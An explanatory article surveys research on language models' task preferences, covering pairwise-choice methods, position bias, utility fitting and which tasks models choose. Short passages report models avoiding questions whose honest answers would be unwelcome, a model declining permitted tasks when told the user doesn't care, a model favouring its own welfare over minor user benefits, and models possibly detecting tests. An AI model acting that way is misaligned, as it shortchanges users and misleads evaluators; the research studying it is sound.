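# Stable style and task preferences in language models, and whether prompts can make use of them

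## What a preference is in a language model, and why it might matter for prompting

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that continue text. Some researchers now study whether a model tends to choose certain kinds of tasks over others, and whether it has its own writing style. If it does, people might get better work from it by writing instructions that suit those tendencies. Whether this helps depends partly on what "preference" means for a program.

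### From predicting text to answering prompts

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, they train it on a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. After enough training, the model can continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it has no settled role yet. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are also common in text.

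Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust it towards the ones that scored well. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) describes the outcome in terms of personas, the characters a model can adopt. By default a chatbot produces what a helpful assistant would say, but a prompt can make it adopt a different character with different preferences. A regular pattern in a model's choices might therefore come from the text it was first trained on, from the scoring, or from the character it has adopted.

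A prompt is the text the model continues. It usually contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, and the user's latest message with any attached documents. Changing the prompt changes the output without retraining the model, whose parameters stay fixed while it answers.

### A disposition to choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. A disposition concerns what happens under certain conditions, so salt is soluble even when dry. The philosopher Guala argues in *Preferences* that economists use the word this way, and that it is useful because it leaves the underlying cause open. In Guala's example, Tony, who once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza, later turns it down on a gut feeling, another time after thinking it over, and eventually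 out of habit. The mechanism differs each time, but in every case Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza. Likewise, a researcher can establish that a model prefers writing metaphors to sorting words without knowing what inside the network causes this.

For a language model the disposition takes the form of a probability. Suppose the model may answer only A or B. It gives each token a score, z, and when it samples in the standard way the chance of A is

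P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B)).

Equal scores give A a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 in A's favour raises it to about 88%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this gap as its basic measure because, in a one-token choice, it fully determines how the model ranks the options. The content of the options, their order and the wording of the question all affect the gap, so its size alone doesn't show why the model favours one option.

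Preferences are also comparative, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes them from notions like "good" that evaluate one item by itself. A model may therefore favour metaphors over sorting without disliking sorting.

Preferences in the sense used here don't require feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a narrow view, on which a desire consists of dispositions that involve no conscious experience, from a wide view that includes dispositions to have such experiences. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) acknowledge that their behavioural tests would not provide strong evidence of preferences in the more demanding senses. The narrow sense is enough for prompting, because a disposition that reliably changes the output matters whether or not the model experiences anything.

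Ability is harder to separate from preference. A model may do well at tasks it seldom chooses, and it may choose a task because it is likely to get it right. In a reply to a reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about experiments on model motivation, one author suggests that a model's report of how much it likes a task is arguably a forecast of its own performance. Similarly, a model that fails to look ahead in an economic game can make moves that resemble an odd preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing predicted and actual outcomes in a game's final round, when the model has no later decisions to anticipate.

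A preference also differs from a refusal under a safety rule. A model trained never to help with a bioweapon should refuse whatever the alternative is, whereas a preference normally gives way if the alternative is good enough. Guala points out that biologists find the indifference points of mice and crabs by varying what an option demands of the animal, for instance by making mice work for different kinds of water. A strict rule has no such point. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since a model might also refuse more often when a request concerns something it disfavours. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore measure refusals and task performance separately.

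A model that underperforms when told to has followed an instruction, and its own preferences may have played no part. Slama and colleagues therefore measure preferences in one set of queries and look for their effects in a separate set, without ever telling the model to act on them.

### One case: the shorter sorting job

Suppose a prompt offers a model two lists of common English words, ten in Task A and twenty in Task B. The prompt asks the model to pick one task, write A or B on the first line, and then alphabetize that list. The model writes A and sorts the ten words. Wang and colleagues use trials like this, in which the longer list is always twice as long as the shorter one.

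Does the model dislike sorting? It might, in the sense that it chooses less sorting over more. It might instead be economical with words and take the shorter output in any task. Or it might have a habit of writing A whatever A contains, which researchers call position bias. Further trials would separate these explanations:

| Further trial | Dislike of sorting | Economy with words | Habit of picking A |
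|---|---|---|---|
| Same lists, with the shorter one now under B | Picks B | Picks B | Picks A |
| Eight or sixteen metaphors to write, order varied | No lean towards eight | Picks eight | Picks A |
| Sorting or metaphors at equal output length, order varied | Picks metaphors | No lean | Picks A |

Wang and colleagues randomly place the shorter list under A or B so that position bias isn't mistaken for a preference for short lists. But a model that always answers A will then pick the shorter list about half the time, as will a model with no preference. Counting the choices separately for each order distinguishes the two. A model can also lean towards both the shorter list and A, as it would if it picked the shorter list in 90 of 100 trials when that list was under A and in 60 of 100 when it was under B.

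To check whether a model is simply saving words, Wang and colleagues compare tedious tasks with creative ones at the same output length, counted in tokens. If the model chooses the short version of the sorting task but the long version of the metaphor task, saving words doesn't fully explain its choices. Their other tedious tasks, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals, help show whether the pattern is specific to sorting or reflects a general avoidance of dull work, which they call tedium aversion. Tokens are an imperfect measure of effort, as they concede, but it is hard to think of a better one.

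Two doubts would remain. First, the model may be choosing the task it does better. Twenty words offer more chances of error than ten, so it would be worth checking whether the model's choices follow its error rates. Second, a forced choice shows only which option ranks higher. The model must pick one even if it has no preference or would rather do neither. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which uses moral dilemmas, also permits the answers "equal" and "depends" to capture indifference. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* includes an opt-out option with its rating fixed at zero. The model would tend to skip a task rated below zero, which is closer to the everyday meaning of dislike.

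### Stated preferences, habits of style, and outcomes

A stated preference is what a model says it would choose when its answer has no consequences, while a revealed preference is what it chooses when it must then carry out the choice, as in the sorting trial. The distinction comes from economics, and researchers draw it in different places. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a model's decisions in concrete scenarios as revealed preferences and contrasts them with the principles it gives in reply to general questions. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios are still hypothetical, because a model told that it controls a runaway trolley does not actually control one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* applies the term "revealed preference" to a one-token answer, with no task for the model to carry out afterward.

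The stricter usage also has a problem. Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments in which people have a reason to choose truthfully because they receive what they choose. People in those experiments care about the money. Having to sort twenty words gives a model a similar reason only if it has some leaning about sorting, and whether it does is the question being studied. Still, the choice determines the model's next task, which is closer to what a user would encounter than an answer to a hypothetical question.

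A stylistic habit is a regularity in a model's vocabulary, punctuation, layout or tone. It can appear in a single answer, without the model being offered an alternative, so it is weaker evidence of preference than it may seem. A person with a strong regional accent does not necessarily prefer that accent to others. Similarly, a model that fills its answers with bullet points might choose the version without them when given two versions of a text.

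It also matters whether a preference concerns the task or what follows from doing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone chooses between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depending on whether they want to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) keeps the task fixed and varies the consequences. A model writes an essay for a competition, and the prompt promises that a sponsor will fund some outcome if the essay wins, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Another prompt asks for the same essay but promises an outcome that the model ranks lower, so any difference between the essays would relate to the promised outcome. The sorting trial promises nothing, so it tests preferences about the task itself, and a result from one design may not hold for the other.

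### Good work and engaged work

Output quality is how well the result meets the task. Researchers can count correct answers when an answer key exists, but open-ended writing needs a comparison. Zhou and Ackerman use a panel of three language models, called LLM judges, to compare pairs of texts. The judges are given the task and both texts, but not the promised outcomes, and they compare each pair in both orders. The win rate is one side's share of the comparisons, excluding ties, so 50% means neither side won more often.

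Engagement is how much a model puts into a task. Researchers can measure it by the length of the answer, the number of times the model uses tools such as web search, the effort a reader sees in the result, or whether the model carries on when it is free to stop. Tagliabue and Dung, for example, place models in a virtual environment with four rooms of letters, where they can read, move to another room or leave. More engagement does not guarantee better work, since a long answer can bury a mistake or miss the point. User engagement is a separate measure of how long people stay in a conversation and how often they come back, and a chatbot could keep someone talking for hours while doing the job badly.

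### The argument for prompting to a preference

The case for taking a model's preferences into account when writing prompts has five premises:

1. Models have regular dispositions in the tasks they choose and the style they write in.
2. These dispositions belong to the model, and not only to the question or the role.
3. A user can present the same work in a form the model favours.
4. Models do better or more engaged work on what they favour.
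5. The gain outweighs the side effects.

Conclusion: users should write prompts to fit the model's preferences.

The argument needs every premise. Someone could be convinced that models have stable preferences and still have no reason to change a single prompt.

Consistent choices would support the claim that models have regular dispositions, but Gilg and colleagues observe that the preferences may belong to the persona and not to the model. This may not matter to a user who only ever deals with the default assistant. Sensitivity to wording would be a more serious problem, because fitting a prompt to a preference means rewording the prompt. If the preference changes with every rewording, the user has no stable preference to fit the prompt to.

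A prompt can present work in a form the model favours, but the work itself has to stay the same. A user who needs twenty words sorted can describe the job as a puzzle or tidy up the instructions. The model may well favour a request for a poem about the words, but that request would not get them sorted.

Most of the dispute is about whether the preferences a model shows when choosing between tasks also affect how well it does them. Slama and colleagues argue that if preferences affect behaviour, users may get different levels of help for reasons they cannot see, and tests of a model's abilities will partly measure its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman argue that pairwise choices show how a model ranks outcomes, but not that a higher-ranked outcome motivates better work. People, for example, often pick the easier of two jobs even though they would have done either equally well. If a model does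 better after a prompt is rewritten to suit its preferences, that would not show that the preferences caused the improvement, because the new prompt may also be clearer or ask for more care.

If a prompt that suits the model improves its answers, the improvement still has to outweigh any drawbacks. The answers could be longer, so that they cost more to generate and take more time to read, or they could shift towards what the model favours and away from what the user needed.

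## How task preferences are measured

Most researchers measure a model's task preferences by pairwise choice. They show the model two tasks, record which one it picks, and repeat this with many pairs until they can give every task a score. The method spread after *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used it to fit utilities, numbers whose differences predict a model's choices. Gilg and colleagues follow the same procedure, as do Zhou and Ackerman.

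### Choosing the tasks and the pairs

A study can only find preferences among the tasks in its pool. Gilg and colleagues draw 6,000 tasks from five existing collections, which include real chatbot conversations, maths problems and harmful requests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a developer's report on a new model, uses artificial tasks that vary in difficulty, topic, type and expected impact. This makes it easy to compare hard tasks with easy ones, but the tasks may not resemble what users ask for. Wang and colleagues had a person read each question taken from the website Quora and reject any with bad grammar, unclear phrasing or a very narrow subject. This removes some noise but limits the ranking to fairly well-written questions.

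The number of pairs grows quickly as tasks are added. A pool of n tasks contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 72 tasks make 2,556 pairs and 6,000 make almost 18 million. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 options and found it impractical to test all 124,750 pairs. They started with a random set of pairs in which every option appeared equally often, and fitted rough utilities. Then they tested more pairs whose options had close utilities and few comparisons so far, refitted, and repeated. Close pairs are more informative than distant ones. Most models would presumably choose a free kayak over an asteroid impact, so testing that pair adds little information.

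Wang and colleagues saved money differently. They had ten categories of twenty numbered questions, and compared each question only with those of the same number in the other categories. This takes 900 pairs instead of all 19,900. However, it splits the pool into twenty groups with no comparisons between them, so scores from different groups aren't directly comparable.

Researchers also have to account for position bias. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders. They usually sample each order ten times because a model's answers vary between samples. Gilg and colleagues and Wang and colleagues randomize the order instead. This takes fewer queries, and position effects should average out over the whole pool, but they may still bias the results for individual pairs.

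### Having the model do the task

Mazeika and colleagues ask the model which of two states of the world it would prefer and tell it to answer only "A" or "B", but they don't act on the answer. Wang and colleagues have the model do the task it picks, as in the sorting trial. For long office assignments from the GDPval collection, they cut the answer off at 300 tokens to save money. They don't tell the model about the cut-off before it chooses.

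Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when people do best by revealing their true preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that their design follows the same logic, but it works only if the model already has some leaning about the task (see the previous section).

Another difficulty is that the model writes its choice before it does the work, so only the announcement of the work in the prompt can influence the choice. The wording of that announcement also varies. The prompt for the office tasks tells the model that it will be assigned one of the two, and "we'd like to know which one you'd prefer". This doesn't quite guarantee that it will get the task it prefers, although the prompt ends with an instruction to begin the chosen task. Giving a model the same pairs with and without the instruction to do the task could test whether its choices change.

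Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an assessment by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Eleos found that the model was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted which ones it chose to perform. The model tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks, yet it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Researchers who want to predict which tasks a model will choose therefore shouldn't rely on asking it, though this result doesn't prove that choices are the truer measure of its preferences.

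A model may also detect that it is being tested and give the answer that seems expected. Wang and colleagues reply that the model has to do the task either way, and that most of their pairs have no obvious right answer. This seems reasonable for a choice between sorting and metaphors, but less so for pairs that include a harmful request, where the expected choice is clear.

### From choices to scores

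The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every task a score, s, and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one task beats the other. Wang and colleagues add a term for position. Let P be the probability that the model chooses task X over task Y, and let d be its lean towards whichever task comes first. Then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s_X − s_Y ± d,

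with a plus sign when X comes first and a minus sign when X comes second. The left side is the log-odds of choosing X: the natural logarithm of the chance of X divided by the chance of Y. A negative d means a lean towards the second task. A computer then searches for the scores and the value of d that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose a model chooses X 90% of the time when X comes first and 50% of the time when X comes second.

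| | Chance of X | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X comes first | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| X comes second | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Position removed | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |

The first row gives s_X − s_Y + d = 2.20, and the second gives s_X − s_Y − d = 0. Adding the equations and halving gives a score gap of 1.10, and subtracting them and halving gives a position term of 1.10. The model therefore favours X and the first position equally strongly. When X comes second, the two effects cancel, so the model chooses X 50% of the time. Without the position effect, it would choose X 75% of the time. Averaging 90% and 50% would give 70%, which slightly understates the preference because 90% is close to the 100% ceiling.

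Many researchers report these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. They convert the scores by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so the gap of 1.10 becomes 191 points. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 600 means odds of 10^1.5, or about 32 to 1, which is a 97% win rate.

Position bias can be larger than most preferences. Wang and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points on the office tasks, which amounts to odds of 257 to 1 in favour of whichever task comes first. If that model preferred one task to another by 300 points, it would still pick the weaker task about 98% of the time when it came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the second option by 639 points. Models that can reason before answering had an average bias of 101 points on these tasks, compared with 417 for the others. A bias measured on one set of material can't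 be reused for another, because even its direction can change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second of two Quora questions but the first of two office tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret position effects differently. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is a way the model has learned to express indifference. As evidence, they show that utilities predict choices better when fitted to the average of both orders.

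The Bradley-Terry model can explain the same pattern without assuming that the language model follows a strategy. When the position term is larger than the gap between two scores, the language model will lean towards the same letter in both orders. This will happen mostly with options it values about equally. Averaging the two orders should also improve the fit under either explanation. Distinguishing the explanations would require testing whether the lean towards "A" disappears when the options are far apart in value, or is merely outweighed. Under both, it makes sense to measure preferences by testing each pair in both orders.

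If a task wins every comparison, its score has no finite best estimate, because raising the score always makes the recorded choices slightly more probable. Wang and colleagues add a penalty on large scores to keep them finite. The exact rating of a task that nearly always wins or loses therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty.

### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstonian model, in which an option has no single fixed utility. Each time the option appears, its utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the option with the higher draw wins. The chance that X beats Y is then

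P = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this model allows choices about some options to be less consistent than choices about others. Suppose the means of two options differ by 1. If each has a variance of 0.5, the one with the higher mean is chosen 84% of the time. If each has a variance of 2, it is chosen only 69% of the time. A vaguely worded task might have a high variance if the language model in effect read it differently on different occasions.

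With this extra flexibility, a utility model of 500 options has 1,000 numbers to fit, so it can match a set of choices partly by accident. Researchers therefore hold back some of the pairs, fit the utilities to the rest, and check how often the option with the higher utility was chosen in the pairs they held back. Zhou and Ackerman did this for seven language models and four kinds of outcome, concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. They required 85% accuracy, and all 28 fits passed, with an average of 94.4% and a low of 88.9%.

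These figures are high, but the test is lenient. It checks only whether the fit predicts which option is chosen more often, so a prediction of 55% counts as correct even when the true rate is 95%. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. Choices between options far apart in value are easy to predict, so a test set full of them will produce a high score even if the utilities are poor at separating close options.

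### Coherence and strength

A model's choices among three tasks are circular if it picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because X would have to score both above and below Z. Researchers measure coherence by the share of such triples that are circular, and a lower share means more coherent choices. The three choices in a triple can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a model choosing at random would average 25% circular triples.

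Position bias alone can produce circular choices. If a model always picks the first option, and the researcher happens to show X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, the model will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, whatever the tasks are. Wang and colleagues keep such cases in, reasoning that the choices are incoherent either way. The cause matters more to someone writing prompts, because a bias towards the first option doesn't show which tasks the model favours.

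Preference strength is the average distance between the fitted win probabilities and 50%. If the favoured task wins 75% of the time in every pair, the strength is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5. Wang and colleagues calculate it after removing the effect of position.

The two measures are related. Suppose a model has a consistent order, X above Y above Z, and chooses each task over the next one down 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it will choose X over Z about 69% of the time. If a researcher records one choice per pair, 22% of such triples will be circular, only slightly below the 25% expected from random choices. If the model instead chooses each task over the next 90% of the time, the figure falls to 2%, even though the order is the same. A low rate of circular choices therefore requires both a consistent order and fairly decisive choices, and a high rate doesn't show which of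 the two is missing.

To measure consistency over repeated questions, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview each of a set of questions 30 times, with different wordings and option orders. The model's answers disagreed with its own majority answer 8% of the time, compared with about 43% if it had chosen between two options at random. This doesn't rule out circular preferences, because a model could have them and still answer every question the same way each time.

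Coherence also doesn't show what rule the choices follow. A model that always picked the task whose name came first in the alphabet would be perfectly coherent. Slama and colleagues tested for this by asking five models to rank a list of entities by preference and then alphabetically. The models made almost no errors in the alphabetical rankings, which did not correlate with their preference rankings.

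### Capability and coherence in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues used these measures to argue that larger models have increasingly coherent values. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

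More capable models chose more decisively and gave more consistent answers when the order of the options changed. They also had a smaller share of circular triples, below 1% in the largest models, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

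The trend is clear, but it's harder to say how much of it concerns values. Decisive choices produce fewer circles, so part of the fall could come from larger models answering more firmly, not from better-ordered preferences. Position bias may also contribute. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in twenty newer models, but when they excluded the seven with the strongest position biases, it was no longer statistically significant on office tasks, though it weakened only moderately on Quora questions.

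The choices were also mostly stated ones, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the options, such as a kayak, can't be given to a model. A few were tasks, including three hours of work on an infographic about the history of mathematics, but the model never had to make the infographic. The study is therefore good evidence that models choose consistently among things they read about. Testing whether they choose their own work as consistently requires studies in which they have to do it.

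### Finding a zero point

All these scores are relative. Adding 500 points to every task's score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of −200 doesn't mean that a model dislikes the task.

The opt-out option mentioned in the previous section provides a zero point for preference ratings. In its tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic included instructions such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction" among the tasks, and told the model to complete whichever of two tasks it preferred. After 75 rounds of comparison, Anthropic set the average rating of the opt-out tasks to zero. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below zero, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. The model generally preferred doing nothing to doing a harmful task, which is a stronger finding than that it ranked harmful tasks last.

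The zero still depends on how the model interprets the opt-out. Post-training rewards assistants for answering, and "Do nothing" is an odd request that leaves little to say. If the model avoids it for that reason, the zero will be too low, and tasks the model would otherwise skip will appear to have positive value. Eleos took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview, using requests for upbeat corporate language. The model wrote it when instructed to. When told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, though it did not do so with other mundane ones. An instruction to pick one of two tasks would not have shown these refusals.

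### Other methods

The quickest alternative is to ask the model to rate each task from 0 to 100, which takes 200 questions for a pool of 200 tasks. But if the model gives most of them 85, the ratings won't show differences that a forced choice would. The model may also use the scale differently from one question to the next, and its ratings are stated preferences.

In direct ranking, a model gives the whole order at once. Slama and colleagues had models rank 36 entities a user might donate to, and compared the result with Elo scores from pairwise choices. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.91 and 0.92 for all five models. This is encouraging because ranking takes far fewer queries. However, a ranking doesn't show how far first place is ahead of second. It also works poorly for long lists, and the models couldn't rank the full set of 72 entities in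 a single query.

Another method is to set no task. Wang and colleagues tell models that they have some free time, or tell them to write about anything they want, and record what they do. Tagliabue and Dung look for "conversational attractors", topics that a model consistently expresses interest in when given neutral prompts, or keeps returning to in different sessions without guidance. They then test whether the model also seeks out those topics when it can choose among several kinds of content.

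Free choice can reveal interests that no researcher thought to include in a pool of tasks. But the model doesn't turn anything down, so its choice may reflect a writing habit and lose in a direct comparison with another task. Small changes to the set-up can also change the result. When Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 with minimal instructions, 90 to 100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness, and most had reached themes such as cosmic unity by 30 turns. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual themes appeared.

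Finally, researchers can attach drawbacks or rewards to the options, which shows how much of one thing a model will give up for another. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to choose between changes meant to improve its own welfare and benefits to users. It chose its own welfare 83% of the time over a minor benefit, such as saving a user a few hours, but only 12% of the time over preventing a minor harm, such as an insult. The choices were hypothetical, and the percentages shifted substantially when Anthropic changed how it introduced the question.

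In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a model's decisions to infer how bad it considers different outcomes. They give the model a patient's details and ask for a diagnosis, with the option to defer. Separately, they ask it how probable the illness is. Leaving deferral aside, a model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever it thinks the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The researchers can therefore work out this ratio from the probability at which the model's diagnoses change. When they asked the models directly for their ratios, all the models struggled to describe the ratios that explained their decisions.

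This method needs an accurate measure of the model's beliefs. If the true belief in a case is 40% and the model reports 20%, the inferred ratio will be wrong. Yamin and colleagues tried several ways of asking, however, and found little difference. The method also recovers only ratios, because doubling all the costs and the randomness in the choices leaves the decisions unchanged. The same limit applies to Elo scores. If the gap between two tasks is 400 points in one model and 200 in another, the first model may have the stronger preference, or it may choose less randomly.

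Games with payoffs can show whether the preferences a model expresses in its answers carry over to its actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares what models did in games with predictions based only on their answers to preference questions. The predictions covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. They were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while the errors for the partner and the environment varied with the game and the model.

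## Which tasks models choose

Language models tend to pick open questions and demanding problems over dull, awkward or harmful work. Much of the evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran three forced-choice experiments on 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. Anthropic has measured similar choices in its Claude models, and Tagliabue and Dung tested whether three Claude models keep choosing their favourite topics when others offer larger rewards.

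### Dull work and creative work

The sorting task is one of three tedious tasks in Wang and colleagues' first experiment. The three creative tasks are writing metaphors, crossword clues and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. The shorter version of each task has 5 to 80 items, or 1 to 16 for metaphors. Each model makes 900 choices, with 30 trials at each of five sizes for each of the six tasks.

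To compare tasks at the same output length, the researchers fit a curve for each model and task, which gives the chance of choosing the shorter version:

P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₂T)),

where T is the average number of tokens the shorter version takes, and a and b are fitted numbers. They average each curve over the model's usual range of lengths, then subtract the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. If a model chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% of the time for creative ones, the gap would be 0.3.

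Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a published index of general ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second result could be chance (p = 0.10). In both groups, more capable models chose the short version of tedious tasks more often. Among the reasoning models, the more capable ones also chose longer creative tasks. With six other measures in place of the index, including release date, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others. All of these correlations were positive, but nine models per group are too few to say how strong the trend is.

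It's also unclear that tedium is the cause. All three tedious tasks have right answers, which the model must give without showing its working, and none of the creative tasks do. A model might still be avoiding mistakes rather than tedium. This explanation fits poorly with the trend, because more capable models should make fewer mistakes with Roman numerals. Still, tasks that have right answers but aren't dull, such as logic puzzles, would be worth adding.

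### Which questions models prefer to answer

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nine of the ten categories came from Quora: concept explanations, troubleshooting, how-to questions, comparisons, factual lookups, hypothetical scenarios, relationship advice, recommendations and ethical judgments.

The tenth category is "leisure". To create it, the researchers asked models to write about anything they wanted, then had Llama 3.3 70B write a Quora-style question that could have prompted each piece. For example, it turned an essay on mycology into a casual question about why fungi are so special.

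Leisure questions scored highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Concept explanation and troubleshooting came next. Recommendations and ethical judgments had strongly negative scores in all 20 models. The gap between a model's top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, which means the model chose the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

The topics that models wrote about freely thus also won direct comparisons, which suggests that free writing reflects more than habit. But the fungi question is itself a request to explain a concept, so leisure questions may do well for the same reasons as the concept questions. The leisure questions are also the only ones in this test that a language model wrote. Although Llama was instructed to imitate messy human questions, a fairer comparison would use human-written questions on the same subjects.

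### What makes a question attractive

To find out what drives these choices, Wang and colleagues expanded the pool to 514 questions and had all 20 models label each one on 15 features. They then estimated how much each feature changes a question's Elo score when the other features stay the same. The last column of the table converts each effect into the chance that a model chooses a question with the feature over an otherwise equal one without it.

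| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo) | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |

The obscenity effect is the largest, but it is based on few questions, since 94% of the labels for this feature were "none". Models also preferred questions with a distressed tone and, less strongly, questions from people who seemed knowledgeable. They slightly avoided questions tied to a particular country or culture.

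Models also preferred questions they had labelled as good or excellent over those they had labelled as poor. This result is the most relevant to prompting, because users can improve how they write. However, the experiment compared different questions, and the well-written ones may also have had more interesting subjects. To isolate the effect of the writing, researchers would have to offer a model careful and careless versions of the same question.

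The researchers call the aversion to unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear. Earlier chatbots praised their users effusively, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training has since hidden this tendency, so that models now avoid questions with unwelcome answers instead of flattering the people who ask them. For example, given a choice between explaining how tides work and telling someone whether their business plan will fail, a model will usually explain the tides if an honest answer about the plan would disappoint the person.

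The aversion is large, but the choices don't support calling it "sycophancy". The model could choose another question and lost nothing by doing so. The experiment doesn't test whether the model answers less honestly when a user asks only about the business plan. The model might also avoid such questions because they are hard to answer well without knowing the person. It doesn't seem to avoid emotional subjects in general, since it likes distressed questions.

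Another difficulty is that the 20 models agreed only moderately on the labels, averaging 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on possible helpfulness, at 0.42. The main results use each model's own labels. When the researchers used the most common label instead, the overall pattern stayed the same, but the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.64 and differed most for obscenity and unwelcome truths.

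Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because a model avoids a question it considers uncomfortable even when other models disagree. But the same reluctance could lead a model both to label a question as uncomfortable and to avoid it, in which case the label would be a sign of the aversion rather than its cause. The effects based on the most common label are more reliable evidence, since a single model's reluctance has little influence on them.

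### Office work

The third experiment uses GDPval, OpenAI's collection of job assignments. Wang and colleagues took 20 assignments from each of nine industry sectors, 180 in all, and had models choose only between assignments from different sectors. Each model made 720 choices, each time starting work on the assignment it picked.

Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest. Real estate ranked lowest, and retail and finance also had negative scores. Manufacturing and health care scored close to zero. Software development tended to score higher in more capable models, as expected given how much coding practice developers include in training.

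The low score for real estate is harder to explain and may have little to do with property. The prompt says that some assignments come with reference files, which the model would receive "at the time of completion", but it also tells the model to begin work immediately, without the files. If real estate assignments depend more on such files, a model could avoid them because it can't get far with the description alone. The researchers acknowledge that sectors differ in many ways besides industry.

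Models agreed less about jobs than about questions. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for question categories and 0.53 for job sectors. It was 0.63 for individual questions and 0.46 for individual jobs. Some pairs showed no agreement about sectors, or slight disagreement. More capable models tended to agree with one another, as did weaker ones. Random variation may account for some of the difference between jobs and questions, since models without reasoning had much stronger position biases on the job assignments. Even so, a user can't assume that two models will have the same job preferences.

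### Difficulty and stakes in Claude models

Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4 showed mainly that the model would rather do nothing than do harmful work. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a larger and more realistic pool of 3,600 tasks, all written by a language model. Of these, 3,170 were based on how people actually use Claude. The other 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own subject. Models again had to complete the task they preferred. Anthropic ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar records.

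A separate model rated every task on seven dimensions. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the choices best. Of all the models tested, Mythos Preview showed the strongest correlation between its choices and difficulty, and it was the only one that significantly favoured tasks with more freedom of action. Difficult tasks in this pool were usually also novel and complex, so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial work over trivial work. The link with difficulty seemed stronger in more capable models, much like the tedium aversion that Wang and colleagues found.

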